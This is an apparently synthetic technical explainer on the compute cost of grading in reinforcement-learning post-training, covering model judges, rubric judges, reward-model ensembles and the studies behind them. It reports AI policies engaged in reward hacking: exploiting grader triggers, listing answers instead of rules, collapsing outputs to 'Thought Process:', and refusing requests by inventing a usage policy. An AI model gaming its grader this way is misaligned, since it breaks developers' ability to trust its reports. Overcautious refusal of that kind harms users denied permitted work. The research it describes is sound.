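# The compute cost of robust grading with model judges and reward ensembles

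## How a model grader scores training and how it is exploited

Reinforcement learning trains a language model on its own attempts. The model answers a prompt, a grader scores the answer, and training adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers use this method after pretraining, the first phase, in which the model learns to predict text. It is one of the main ways they teach models to reason through mathematics, write software and follow instructions.

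The policy is the model being trained. A rollout is one complete output that the policy produces for a prompt, such as a sentence, a proof, or an agent's whole run at a programming task. The grader turns each rollout into a reward. A few lines of code can grade arithmetic, but nobody can write such a program for medical advice or short stories, so developers use other models to grade these, and those models make mistakes. Their score is therefore a proxy reward, a stand-in for the quality the developer wants. A policy can increase this reward by doing better work or by producing output that the grader wrongly accepts. Gaining reward through the grader's errors is exploitation, which most of the literature calls reward hacking. One defence is to use more computation for each grade.

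### One training step

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a widely used algorithm for this kind of training. It takes a prompt, has the policy write a group of G rollouts, and obtains a reward r from the grader for each. It then compares each rollout with its own group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s}$$

Here r̄ is the group's average reward, s is the standard deviation, which measures how widely the group's rewards spread, and A is the rollout's advantage. The update makes rollouts with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely, within limits on how far the policy can move in one update.

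If the grader correctly accepts one rollout in a group of four and rejects the other three, the mean reward is 0.25, the accepted rollout gets an advantage of about +1.73, and each rejected one gets about −0.58. If the grader also wrongly accepts one of the three bad rollouts, the mean rises to 0.5 and both accepted rollouts get +1. The mistake rewards a rollout that should have been penalized and cuts the good rollout's advantage by over two fifths. If the grader accepts all four, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt.

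GRPO often uses far more rollouts per prompt than older methods because it measures each rollout's advantage entirely against the other rollouts for the same prompt, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. Each rollout needs a grade. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's account of its first reasoning models, reports a run with 32 questions per step and 16 rollouts per question. That makes 512 grades per step, or about 5.3 million over the run's 10,400 steps.

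### Kinds of grader, from cheap to expensive

DeepSeek could produce millions of grades because its grader for this run was a set of rules. A program compared the final answer to a math problem with the known answer, or ran submitted code against test cases. These checks take almost no compute compared with generating the rollout, though a heavy test suite can take a significant amount.

A reward model is a language model that reads the prompt and the rollout in one forward pass and outputs a single number instead of text. Developers usually train it on pairs of answers to give a higher score to the one an annotator preferred. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) note in their survey, *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, that graders that write a critique before scoring tend to judge reasoning better than single-score models built on the same base, but usually take longer.

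A judge is a language model that a developer prompts to score or compare rollouts. The kind that uses less compute answers immediately. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) had judges give an integer from 0 to 9 and weighted each possible score by the probability the judge assigned to it, which yields a finer-grained reward than a single integer. Such a judge uses about as much compute as a reward model of the same size, because nearly all the compute goes to reading the input. A reasoning judge writes a chain of thought before it answers, which takes more compute. In the same experiments, the policy could write at most 2,048 tokens (word fragments) per answer, while the judge could write up to 4,096 to evaluate it. Liu and colleagues observe that reasoning judges can use at least as much compute as the policy.

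Rubric judges check a rollout against a list of criteria written for that prompt, for example "names the maximum daily dose". Each criterion k has a weight w, and the judge returns a verdict g of 1 or 0. With positive weights only, the reward is the share of the total weight that the rollout earns:

$$R = \frac{\sum_k w_k\, g_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

The price of grading depends on the number of criteria and the judge. *Autorubric* (2026), a framework for this kind of grading, trained a small policy on prompts with an average of 7.44 criteria, and judging cost about $12 over 50 steps. Its settings imply about 12,800 rollouts, or roughly a tenth of a cent per rollout. A frontier reasoning judge would cost much more on long answers.

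Agentic graders, which investigate before they score, are among the graders that use the most compute. *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026) deals with software repair, where a grader that uses little compute receives only the problem statement and the proposed patch. An agentic grader first explores the project's files and writes either a new test or a rubric specific to that codebase. Every candidate patch for the same problem can then be graded with that test or rubric, which spreads the compute used to create it. A grader that opens files and runs commands afresh for each rollout can't spread its compute this way.

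This order is rough, since a small reasoning judge can use less compute than a very large reward model. The kinds of grader also err differently. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of grader errors, Gupta and Joshi (2026) find that answer-matching rules mostly err by rejecting correct work in an unexpected format, while model judges tend to err by accepting bad work. On one set of mathematics problems, a rule checker produced 10.4% false negatives and no false positives, while a model grader produced 16.2% false negatives and 33.6% false positives.

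DeepSeek kept reward models away from its reasoning tasks because of this danger. It used them for general helpfulness, but only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of its final training stage, because training against them for longer risked exploitation. *DeepSeek-R1* describes a case where the helpfulness reward kept rising while the policy's results in competitive programming fell.

### Why training finds the mistakes

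No policy needs to understand its grader in order to exploit it. Rollouts vary, some happen to contain a feature that the grader overrates, and the update makes those rollouts more likely. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) puts this into a formula with an idea from population genetics. If a behaviour appears in a fraction π of rollouts and has mean advantage Ā, then each batch adds to its log-weight, a measure of how strongly the policy favours it, the amount

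$$\Delta\theta = \kappa\eta \cdot \pi \cdot \bar{A}$$

where κη is a constant of the training recipe. Suppose that careful checking appears in half of all rollouts with a mean advantage of 0.1, and that a trick appears in one rollout in fifty with a mean advantage of 1.5. Careful checking gains 0.05 units per batch and the trick 0.03. Once the trick has spread to a tenth of rollouts it gains up to 0.15, and it is now the fastest-growing behaviour in the policy. (Its advantage shrinks later, when most of the group uses it.) Only the grade enters the formula. Whether the rollout deserved that grade makes no difference.

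The formula also suggests that a mistake stays harmless as long as the policy never produces the feature, because π is then zero and training has nothing to amplify. A grader can therefore have a serious flaw for hundreds of steps before it affects training.

### Random errors and errors with a trigger

A hypothetical judge checks whether customer-service replies state a refund policy correctly. A software fault makes it accept one in ten wrong replies, whatever they contain. This error is random, so training makes a wrong reply more probable in one step but makes similar replies less probable in the next, and no way of writing a reply triggers the fault more often.

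Now suppose the fault is gone, but the judge accepts any reply containing the phrase "as our records confirm". At the start of training, one wrong reply in a hundred might contain it, so this judge's false-positive rate, the share of bad outputs it accepts, is only 1%, a tenth of the faulty judge's rate. But because the judge accepts every reply with the phrase, training reinforces its use, and the false-positive rate may end near 100%.

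*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes random errors from systematic ones. Random errors do not depend on the prompt or the output once the true verdict is fixed, so their rate stays constant through training. Systematic errors depend on the prompt and the output, so their rate can change as the policy learns to trigger or avoid them.

Gupta and Joshi compared random and systematic grading errors by adding faults to a perfect checker for long decimal sums, where correctness is known. Moderate levels of random error delayed learning but had little effect on final performance. Rejecting correct answers in a common format had a similar effect, because the policy stopped using that format. Systematic false positives did lasting damage, and the amount depended on what triggered them. Accuracy reached 85.6% with a perfect checker, but stalled at 64.3%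 when the checker also accepted any answer containing "Certainly" and fell to 0.6% when the trigger was "python".

A policy that opens with "Certainly" still does the sum properly, whereas one that writes "python" goes on to write imitation code and make up the code's output. Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with a trigger's conditional advantage, which is the average advantage, under true grades, of the outputs that contain the trigger. Common triggers led to collapse when this value was negative and to a plateau when it was positive. Rare triggers with a positive value could still spread because they appeared alongside correct work, but those with a negative value tended to die out.

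A grader's error rate before training predicts little about the quality of the resulting policy. In one comparison, the first checker accepted wrong answers close to the true value on either side, while the second accepted them on only one side. The second checker made strictly fewer mistakes at the start but produced a worse policy, apparently because the policy learned to overestimate or underestimate consistently.

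Similar faults also occur without being planted. Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, asked models for a general rule explaining why some trains in a puzzle go east, such as "it carries a red car". The checker tested only whether the answer gave each train the right direction. Models trained with reinforcement learning often skipped the rule and listed the eastbound trains by name. In a controlled run, a gap between this checker's score and a stricter checker's opened midway through training and kept widening. The stricter checker renamed the trains before testing the answer, which took hardly any extra compute, and a policy trained against it showed almost no gap. Model judges can fail more crudely. Gupta and Joshi cite a run in which 94% of the policy's outputs shrank to the words "Thought Process:", which the judge accepted.

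The policy can't control some systematic errors. A wrong entry in an answer key misgrades one question every time, but the policy can't cause the same error on other questions by changing its wording. The survey finds that errors of this kind reduce accuracy gradually or stay bounded.

### Measuring exploitation without knowing true quality

Unlike an arithmetic answer, a medical reply can't be checked against a right answer at every step. Researchers therefore train the policy against one grader and score the same rollouts with a reference judge, which is a stronger judge or panel not used in training.

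Liu and colleagues used a large open model, gpt-oss-120b, to label the training data for smaller judges, trained policies against those judges, and then scored the results with the large model. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, used three frontier models from different companies as their reference. These models applied the same rubrics as the training judge, so any disagreement came from the judges and not the criteria. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, instead used an ordinary judge's score as the reference and deliberately worsened the proxy by adding a bonus of 0.5 whenever the output showed a chosen feature, such as self-praise.

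The simplest measure of robustness is the gap between the proxy score and the reference score. The growth of this gap matters more than its size, because the reference judge may just be stricter from the start. The usual sign of exploitation is a gap that widens while the reference score stalls or falls.

Wang and colleagues also measure the step at which exploitation begins. They define it as the first step at which the gap exceeds a threshold and the planted feature is common among high-scoring outputs. Because any threshold is arbitrary, they tried twelve pairs of thresholds and used the most frequent result. Exploitation began between steps 68 and 478 in six of the eight settings and never began in the other two. On instruction-following tasks, the policy took 116 steps to exploit a bonus for particular words and 478 to exploit a bonus for self-praise. The words tended to appear in otherwise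 good answers and the self-praise in poorer ones, which is consistent with the arithmetic results.

The last measure is the share of new reward that the reference judge rejects. Every 25 steps, Mahmoud and colleagues took the rubric criteria that the training judge had just begun to credit and calculated the fraction, by weight, that all three reference models rejected. Under a weak judge on medical questions, this fraction rose from 39% to 65% over training, while under a stronger one it stayed between 15% and 21%. These are probably underestimates, since a criterion doesn't count as rejected if even one reference model accepts it. Consistent with this measure, the policy trained on the weak judge peaked at step 200 on an outside medical benchmark and then lost a quarter of its gain.

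All three measures inherit the faults of the reference. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, some policies scored very well with gpt-oss-120b by refusing the request, inventing a usage policy that forbade it, and then declaring the refusal appropriate. Proxy and reference both made this error, so comparing them did not reveal it. A rubric can also leave out something that matters. Mahmoud and colleagues found that, even with the stronger judge, judges working without the rubric preferred the model as it was before training.

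A developer with spare compute can have a judge grade each response several times, let it reason for longer, or use larger judges or more of them. Which of these errors can the extra compute remove, and how much does it take?

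## How to count grading compute and what share it takes

A reinforcement learning run uses compute for rollouts, grading and updates. Developers can estimate the arithmetic in each from the sizes of the models and the number of tokens they process. The grading share is the compute used for grading divided by the total for all three.

### The formula

A language model performs about 2 operations per parameter, or weight, for every token it reads or writes, one multiplication and one addition. Training on a token takes about 6 operations per parameter, 2 to process the token as usual and 4 to work backwards through the model's layers to find how each parameter should change.

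Suppose the policy has N parameters and writes rollouts of L tokens. Writing one rollout takes 2NL operations and training on it takes 6NL. The grader has M parameters, reads R tokens and writes W tokens per call, and the developer calls it k times per rollout, so grading takes 2kM(R + W) operations. Dividing this by the total and cancelling a factor of 2 gives

$$\text{grading share} = \frac{kM(R+W)}{kM(R+W) + 4NL}$$

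Mixture-of-experts models use only part of their weights on each token, so for these models N and M count only the weights in use.

In a simple case, the grader is as large as the policy (M = N) and reads the whole rollout and little else (R = L). A single reward model generates no tokens, so it adds 1 unit of NL to the 4 already in the denominator and takes 20% of the compute. The table covers other graders of the same size. Its last column compares the compute of the whole run with that of a run whose grader uses no compute. A simple rule uses almost none.

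| Grader | Grading work, in units of NL | Grading share | Total compute compared with free grading |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reward model | 1 | 20% | 1.25× |
| Five reward models | 5 | 56% | 2.25× |
| One reasoning judge that writes L/2 tokens | 1.5 | 27% | 1.38× |
| Eight samples of that judge | 12 | 75% | 4× |
| Eight samples, with the reading cached | 5 | 56% | 2.25× |
| Sixteen samples, without caching | 24 | 86% | 7× |

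Caching saves compute here because all eight samples start from the same text. A server can store the intermediate results of processing the rollout and reuse them for each sample, so the judge processes L tokens once and generates L/2 tokens eight times.

Grading's share of compute can't go above 100%, so it flattens as grading grows, while total compute keeps rising in proportion to 1/(1 − share). Going from eight samples to sixteen raises the share by only 11 points, but the second eight samples use exactly as much compute as the first eight. A developer who uses 75% of a fixed compute budget on grading has a quarter left for rollouts and updates, and so gets a quarter of the training steps that would be possible if grading took no compute.

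The size of the grader relative to the policy matters as much as the number of calls. A single reward model ten times as large as the policy takes 71% of the compute, and one a tenth as large takes 2.4%. Rollout length doesn't affect the share if the grader reads each rollout in full and writes in proportion to its length, because L then cancels, but it matters a lot if the grader sees only the end. For example, if a policy reasons for 9,000 tokens and then gives a 1,000-token answer, and an equally large judge reads only the answer and writes 1,000 tokens about it, grading takes under 5% of the compute.

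### What the formula leaves out

The rule of 2 operations per parameter leaves out attention, the part of the model that relates each token to the earlier ones. Attention takes more compute per token as the text gets longer, so it adds little for a short answer but can be a large part of the total for an agent's rollout of 100,000 tokens. A grader that reads the whole rollout also uses compute for attention, so leaving it out distorts the total more than grading's share.

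Some algorithms also run models that the formula doesn't include. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older method than GRPO, trains a critic, a second model that predicts the reward. Many recipes also run a frozen copy of the starting policy, called a reference model, on every rollout to measure how far the policy has moved. A reference model adds 2NL operations and lowers a single reward model's share from 20% to 17%. Without a reference model, a critic as large as the policy adds at least 6NL and lowers the share from 20% to 12.5% or less. Developers can also train on each batch of rollouts more than once. With four passes, the update takes 24NL operations and the reward model's share drops to 7%.

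Discarding rollouts after grading raises the reward model's share of compute. Many systems drop a group if all its rollouts received the same grade. If half the rollouts are dropped, the update takes an average of 3NL per rollout instead of 6NL, and the reward model's share rises from 20% to 29%. Such waste is common. In *RL Systems Mind the Gap*, Chen, Cheang and Patel (2026) trained the open model GLM-5 on programming tasks and found that, on average, 55% of the problems were passed by every rollout.

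The formula excludes tool execution. An agent may spend minutes waiting for a compiler or a test suite, which runs mainly on CPUs. This takes time and costs money but involves almost no model arithmetic.

### How many calls each format needs

If a judge scores each rollout separately, a group of G rollouts needs G calls. A rubric judge that checks one criterion at a time needs one call per criterion for each rollout. Comparing rollouts in pairs takes more compute, because a group contains G(G − 1)/2 pairs. Developers often run the judge on each pair twice, with the order swapped, because many judges favour the answer in a particular position.

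| Format | Calls per group | G = 8 | G = 16 | G = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate scores | G | 8 | 16 | 64 |
| Each pair once | G(G − 1)/2 | 28 | 120 | 2,016 |
| Each pair in both orders | G(G − 1) | 56 | 240 | 4,032 |

Groups of 8 or 16 rollouts are usual, but Chen and colleagues mention 64 for a hard task such as writing low-level GPU code, where good rollouts are rare. Counting judge calls understates the extra reading that comparisons require, because the judge reads two rollouts for each one. If it compares every pair in a group of G rollouts once, it reads G − 1 times as much as it would if it scored each rollout separately. It also writes (G − 1)/2 times as much, if it writes the same amount per call.

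Liu and colleagues tried both formats with groups of eight rollouts. In the pairwise version, a rollout's reward was the share of the other seven that it beat. Training took roughly six times longer on the same hardware, so they ran no larger pairwise experiments. Judging each pair once multiplies the judge's reading by 7 and its writing by 3.5, so a sixfold slowdown is about what one would expect if judging were the bottleneck.

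The formula gives a smaller increase in total compute. For a judge that writes L/2 tokens per call, moving from separate scores to one comparison per pair raises the grading share from 27% to 69% and multiplies total compute by 2.3. Time can grow faster than compute because the GPUs are divided in advance between policy and judge, so the policy's GPUs sit idle when the judge's GPUs fall behind.

### Why operations, time and money disagree

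Developers pay for GPU time, and a model uses much less of it to read a token than to write one. To write a token, the GPU has to fetch the model's weights from memory, which takes longer than the arithmetic. Each new token depends on the one before, so the GPU repeats the fetch for every token. When a model reads, all the tokens are available from the start, so one fetch serves thousands of them.

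*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives timings for one PPO step with a 70-billion-parameter policy on 64 GPUs. Generating 128 answers of 512 tokens each takes 30 to 45 seconds and is limited by memory bandwidth. Scoring them with a reward model takes 5 to 8 seconds, about a sixth as long, and is limited by arithmetic speed.

Generating many rollouts in parallel spreads each fetch over more tokens, but rollouts end at different times. In *RollPacker*, Gao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found that the longest response in a batch was 25 to 32 times as long as the median. If the system waits for every rollout before updating the policy, most GPUs sit idle near the end. *History Rhymes* (2025) reports that the first GPU to finish was idle for about 76% of the rollout phase.

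Gao and colleagues also timed each stage of training for a 14-billion-parameter policy with a 7-billion-parameter judge, on 32 GPUs. If the judge read each rollout once and wrote very little, the formula divides the arithmetic quite differently from the clock:

| | Rollouts | Grading | Updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated operations | 22% | 11% | 67% |
| Measured time | 71% | 7% | 22% |

By this estimate, an operation took nearly ten times as long in a rollout as in an update, counting idle time, and about five times as long in a rollout as in grading. A grader that mostly processes input therefore takes a smaller share of the time than of the operations. A reasoning judge doesn't have this advantage, because it generates tokens one at a time, as the policy does.

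The same imbalance affects how developers divide their hardware. In one run, Chen and colleagues gave 192 GPUs to rollouts and 64 to updates, although updates involve about three times as much arithmetic. The 64 GPUs still spent 30% of their time waiting for rollouts and used only 10.5% of their theoretical capacity. In the GLM-5 run, which gave 128 GPUs to each task, the update GPUs waited 74% of the time. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI compute, likewise warns that two workloads in a company's budget can cost the same but involve different amounts of arithmetic, because one keeps its GPUs busier.

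**Hiding the delay.** A system can send each rollout to the grader as soon as the policy finishes it, while the policy goes on writing others. *Breaking the Exploration Bottleneck* (2025) works out the effect for a run in which rollouts took 40 seconds per step, grading 60 and the update 15. One after another, these take 115 seconds. If grading overlaps with rollouts, the step takes as long as the slower of the two plus the update:

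$$\max(40, 60) + 15 = 75 \text{ seconds}$$

The step is a third shorter, but the grader still runs for 60 seconds on hardware the developer has to pay for. Some of that cost disappears if the judge can run on GPUs that would otherwise be waiting for the last rollouts. Gao and colleagues' system does something close to this. It lets judge models share GPUs with other work and changes their allocation as the load changes.

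Commercial providers also charge more for tokens a model writes than for tokens it reads. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2-Flash* reports a launch price of $0.10 per million tokens read and $0.30 per million written. A judge that writes half as many tokens as it reads does a third of its arithmetic while writing, but at these prices writing makes up 60% of the bill.

OpenAI's fine-tuning service charges for a model grader twice, once for its running time and once for its tokens. OpenAI's *Billing guide for the Reinforcement Fine Tuning API* sets a price of $100 per hour for training o4-mini, a small reasoning model, and the billed hours include the time graders spend running. If the grader is an OpenAI model, the customer also pays the ordinary rates for all the tokens it uses. When grading takes one hour of a four-hour job, it accounts for $100 of the $400 charged for training time, before token charges.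 Program graders cost only the time they take. The guide warns that grading with a reasoning model may take ten times as long as with one that answers directly, and advises customers to choose the smallest grader that is good enough.

These prices will soon be out of date. OpenAI is closing the service, and existing customers can start new jobs only until January 6, 2027, according to a notice quoted in *OpenAI's self-serve fine-tuning availability*, a thread on its developer forum. Microsoft (2026) offers reinforcement fine-tuning of o4-mini on its own platform. In April it added three sizes of GPT-4.1 as graders, partly to let customers control the cost.

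### What developers have measured

Grading takes very little time when the grader is a rule and the rollouts are long. *History Rhymes* found that rollouts took 91% of training time for a mathematics model with responses of up to 16,000 tokens, and 84% for a code model. At 32,000 tokens or more, rollouts took over 95%, leaving less than 5% for grading and updates together. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, cites earlier measurements that put the rollout share at roughly 70%, 85% and over 90%.

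Gao and colleagues measured three kinds of grader in otherwise similar runs. Rules for mathematics took 5% of the time, the 7-billion-parameter judge took 7%, and running code against tests took 13%, even though it involves no model. The judge took a small share of the time because it was half the size of the policy and the policy could write up to 16,000 tokens.

Grading with a rubric judge took a much larger share in *Breaking the Exploration Bottleneck*. The policy had 7 billion parameters and the judge 32 billion, and each ran on its own eight-GPU machine. A step used 64 medical prompts with 8 rollouts each. The judge checked an average of 11.5 criteria per rollout, with a separate call for each criterion, for a total of 5,888 calls. Grading took 60 of the step's 115 seconds, or 52%.

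The formula gives 93% if the judge rereads each rollout for every criterion. One reason for the gap is that reading is fast. Another may be caching, since the judge's prompt puts the conversation before the criterion, so a server can process the conversation once and reuse the result. With perfect caching, and without counting the judge's short explanations, the formula gives 53%.

The same experiment shows that grading time doesn't fall in proportion to the number of operations. The developers replaced the judge with a mixture-of-experts model that uses about 3 billion parameters per token, roughly a tenth as many as the original judge. Grading time fell from 60 to 18 seconds, a factor of a little over three. The policy's score on a medical benchmark also fell, from 56.4 to 48.9. They call this a slight degradation, but the policy had started at 23.4, so it lost over a fifth of its improvement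 with the replacement judge.

Liu and colleagues used reasoning judges of 4 or 8 billion parameters, about the same size as their policies. They gave four machines with eight GPUs each to training and another four to the judge, so half of the hardware was reserved for grading. A run of 1,200 steps took about 120 hours, or about 3,800 GPU-hours on the judge's machines. Their 8-billion-parameter judge wrote about 980 tokens of reasoning per grade. If an equally large policy writes a 1,000-token answer, the formula puts grading at 33% of operations. The 50% hardware share counts reserved machines, whether or not the judge kept them busy, and probably also reflects how slowly models generate text.

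#### Xiaomi's $2.6 million run

The largest run with a published breakdown is in Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (October 2026). The larger of its two models, MiMo-V2.6-Pro, has 1.02 trillion parameters and uses 42 billion of them on each token. Reinforcement learning for this model cost $2.6 million. Rollouts took 43.8% of this, updates 43.5% and grading 12.7%, so Xiaomi spent about $330,000 on grading.

Each training step used 1,568 prompts with 16 rollouts each, or about 25,000 rollouts, and a typical rollout was 110,000 to 150,000 tokens long. If the 30 steps Xiaomi charts make up the whole run, it paid about 44 cents to grade each rollout, over four hundred times the price in the small *Autorubric* experiment. Grading was still modest next to the cost of such long rollouts, at 29 cents for every dollar spent on them.

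The share is low partly because judges don't do all the grading. Coding made up 68% of the training tasks, and most of its reward comes from running tests. The cybersecurity tasks, 4% of the mix, need only a string comparison, which takes almost no compute. Xiaomi uses graders that open files and run code, but for most coding tasks a single grader examines a whole group of rollouts, and only when some passed and others failed. Grading ran alongside the rollouts, so it added little delay, but it still adds to the total compute.

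The even split between rollouts and updates again differs from the operation count, which implies that updates should take three times as long as rollouts. Each operation in a Xiaomi rollout therefore took about three times as long as one in an update. The ratio was nearly ten in the run that Gao and colleagues timed, where the system waited for the slowest rollout. Xiaomi's system interrupts unfinished rollouts and resumes them in a later step, which keeps its GPUs busier.

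#### Dividing a fixed budget

Wilhelm and Kao (2026), in *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?*, looked for the best way to divide a roughly fixed number of operations. They trained a 3-billion-parameter policy on mathematics with GRPO, using two rollouts per prompt and several kinds of reward. In the best runs with rule-based rewards, updates took about 72% of the operations. That share was about 44% when the reward came from a 7-billion-parameter process reward model, which scores each step of the reasoning and not only the answer.

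Wilhelm and Kao attribute the drop to the grader using up part of the budget, and they reject the reading that a policy with a better grader needs less training. Their own accounting supports them. They used LoRA, which trains small added matrices instead of all the weights, and counted an update at slightly over 85% of its full compute. With the usual 2 operations per parameter per token for rollouts and 6 for full updates, one update per rollout puts the update share at about 72% without a reward model. With one, updates take about 43% of the compute, rollouts about 17%, and grading about 40%. These figures follow from the operation counts, without a search for the best division of compute.

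The extra grading produced little measurable improvement. The best policy trained with the process reward model answered 71.4% of the test questions correctly, compared with 69.8% to 70.8% for the best policies trained with rules. With 500 questions, differences of this size could easily be chance. A learned grader also has less room to help in mathematics, where rules already work.

#### Why the shares are so far apart

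| Run | Policy and grader | Grading share | Share of what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | 14B policy, 7B judge | 7% | Step time |
| *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* | 70B policy, one reward model | About 10% | Step time |
| Xiaomi | 42B active parameters, tests and agentic graders | 12.7% | Dollars |
| Wilhelm and Kao | 3B policy, 7B process reward model | About 40% | Operations (estimated) |
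| Liu and colleagues | 4B to 8B policies, 4B or 8B reasoning judges | 50% | GPUs reserved |
| *Breaking the Exploration Bottleneck* | 7B policy, 32B judge, 11.5 criteria | 52% | Step time |

Most of the spread comes from differences in the quantities in the formula. The judge in the first row is half the size of its policy, while the judge in the last row is more than four times as large as its policy and gets a separate call for every criterion. In Liu and colleagues' runs, the judge could generate twice as many tokens as the policy. Xiaomi's policy generates so many tokens that even a compute-heavy grader uses little compute by comparison.

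The rest of the variation comes from what each group measured. For the same run, grading's shares of operations, time and reserved GPUs can differ by a factor of two or more, so the rows can't be ranked against each other. No developer in the table reports all three.

Small changes in the setup can also greatly increase grading's share of the time. If the judge in the first row took ten times as long to grade, as OpenAI warns a reasoning model might, its share would rise from 7% to 43%. Faster rollouts would also raise the share, because grading would then be a larger part of a shorter step. Gao and colleagues observed this after they reduced the time their system lost to long rollouts. If rollouts in the first row took half as long and nothing else changed, grading's share would rise from 7% to 11%.

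## Ensembles of reward models

An ensemble combines the scores of several reward models into one reward. If the members make different mistakes, a rollout that exploits a flaw in one still gets low scores from the others. An ensemble of five members, each as large as the policy, uses 56% of a run's operations.

To build an ensemble, developers train k reward models that differ in some respect. The smallest difference is the random seed for fine-tuning, which sets the order of the training examples and the starting values of the layer that outputs the score. Members can also learn from different preference data or start from separately pretrained models. Every member then scores every rollout, and a formula turns the k scores into one reward.

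### Combining the scores

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three formulas: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a penalty for disagreement. If member i gives a rollout the score Rᵢ, these are

$$R_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} R_i$$

$$R_{\text{min}} = \min_i R_i$$

$$R_{\text{penalised}} = R_{\text{mean}} - \lambda \cdot \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\left(R_i - R_{\text{mean}}\right)^2$$

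In the last formula, the sum divided by k is the variance of the members' scores, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, also tried the median and a penalty based on the standard deviation.

The table applies these rules to four invented rollouts, each with scores from five members and with λ = 0.5.

| Rollout | Scores | Mean | Median | Minimum | Penalised mean |
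|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good answer | 1.0, 1.0, 1.0, 0.9, 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Bad answer that one member overrates | 6, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1.2 | 0 | 0 | −1.7 |
| Excellent answer that one member underrates | 2, 2, 2, 2, −1 | 1.4 | 2 | −1 | 0.7 |
| Bad answer that every member overrates | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Under the mean, one member's mistake ranks the bad answer in the second row above the good one. The minimum and the penalised mean avoid this error, but they also rank the excellent answer below the good one, because they lower the reward whether the outlying member scores too high or too low. No rule catches the bad answer in the last row, because the members agree on its score.

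Taking the minimum works only if the members' scores are comparable. Training on pairs of answers determines only the difference between a pair's two scores. One member might score a pair 5 and 4 while another scores it 1 and 0, and both would fit the data equally well. The minimum would then always come from the second member. Eisenstein and colleagues prevent this by adding a small term to the training loss that pushes the two scores in each pair to sum to zero. The mean doesn't have this problem in GRPO, because a constant added to every rollout's score in a group cancels out when the algorithm subtracts the group's average.

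### Coste and colleagues' experiment

Coste and colleagues were the first to study ensembles as a defence against exploitation in language-model training. Their reference judge was a 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on human preferences. The policy had 1.4 billion parameters, and the reward models under test had 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion.

For the training data, the starting policy generated two answers to each of about 46,000 instructions, and the reference judge labeled the better one. In one version of the data, Coste and colleagues flipped a quarter of these labels to match the approximate rate at which human annotators disagree. Each ensemble had five members that differed only in their fine-tuning seed. All were trained on the full dataset, because training a member on less data makes it a worse reward model.

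The first test was best-of-n selection, in which the policy writes n answers and the system keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. It involves no training, and raising n increases the optimisation pressure. Coste and colleagues went up to n = 12,500, and generating and scoring that many answers for each of 1,000 prompts took about 700 GPU-hours. With clean labels and 44-million-parameter members, all three formulas ended with reference scores about 30% higher than the average single member. With noisy labels, the improvement reached about 75%. The mean's reference score eventually declined in the noisy case, but the scores for the minimum and the penalised mean did not.

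They then trained the policy with PPO for 3,000 steps. Such runs often include a KL penalty, which reduces the reward as the policy's output probabilities move away from those of the starting model. Without this penalty, the minimum and the penalised mean reduced exploitation but did not stop it. With a penalty weight of 0.01, both stopped it without noticeably reducing performance. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2 to prevent exploitation, and the policy then improved much less.

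With noisy labels, the variance of the members' scores during PPO grew about 2.5 times when the policy trained on the mean, but only about 20% when it trained on the penalised mean. This shows why the formula mattered, as the policy trained on the mean was moving towards outputs that some members overrated.

Coste and colleagues found that adding a fourth member to an ensemble of three helped noticeably, but adding a fifth usually made little difference. They also found that a reward model's loss on held-out data did not predict whether a policy would exploit it. In one comparison, the member with the highest loss resisted exploitation. A developer therefore can't rely on held-out loss to choose a single member to replace the ensemble.

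### Why pretraining matters

Eisenstein and colleagues, at Google, tested ensembles on human preference data and reached a less optimistic conclusion. They suspected that members with the same pretraining would share many mistakes. To test this, they pretrained T5, an older Google language model, five times at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters). The five versions had different starting weights and saw different samples of the pretraining text. They then fine-tuned each version with five random seeds, which gave 25 reward models per size for each of three tasks: summarising Reddit posts, acting as a helpful assistant, and writing factually accurate news summaries.

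The 25 reward models had almost the same accuracy on held-out examples, with a standard deviation of at most 1.2 percentage points. Their scores diverged when one of them was used to choose the outputs. When a 3-billion-parameter model picked the best of 64 Reddit summaries, the average reward rose from 0.67 to 2.88 by its own scores. The gain was 89% as large when scored by models with the same pretraining, but only 76% as large when scored by models with different pretraining. Two models picked the same summary out of 64 in 43% of cases if they shared their pretraining and in 26% if they did not.

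A plausible reason is that fine-tuning mostly reuses features the model learned in pretraining. Two members with the same features tend to give similar scores to text unlike the preference data, even if their fine-tuning seeds differ.

Ensembles of five reward models followed the same pattern. On the Reddit task, a larger T5 reward model judged the chosen summaries against those of the starting policy. Summaries chosen by a single 3-billion-parameter reward model won 85.3% of the time. The win rate rose to 87.3% when summaries were chosen by the mean score of five models with different fine-tuning seeds, and to 90.0% with five models with different pretraining seeds.

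The gap was wider in reinforcement learning with small reward models. The next table gives the reference score on the assistant task for policies trained against reward models with 220 million parameters. A smaller KL weight lets the policy move further from its starting point.

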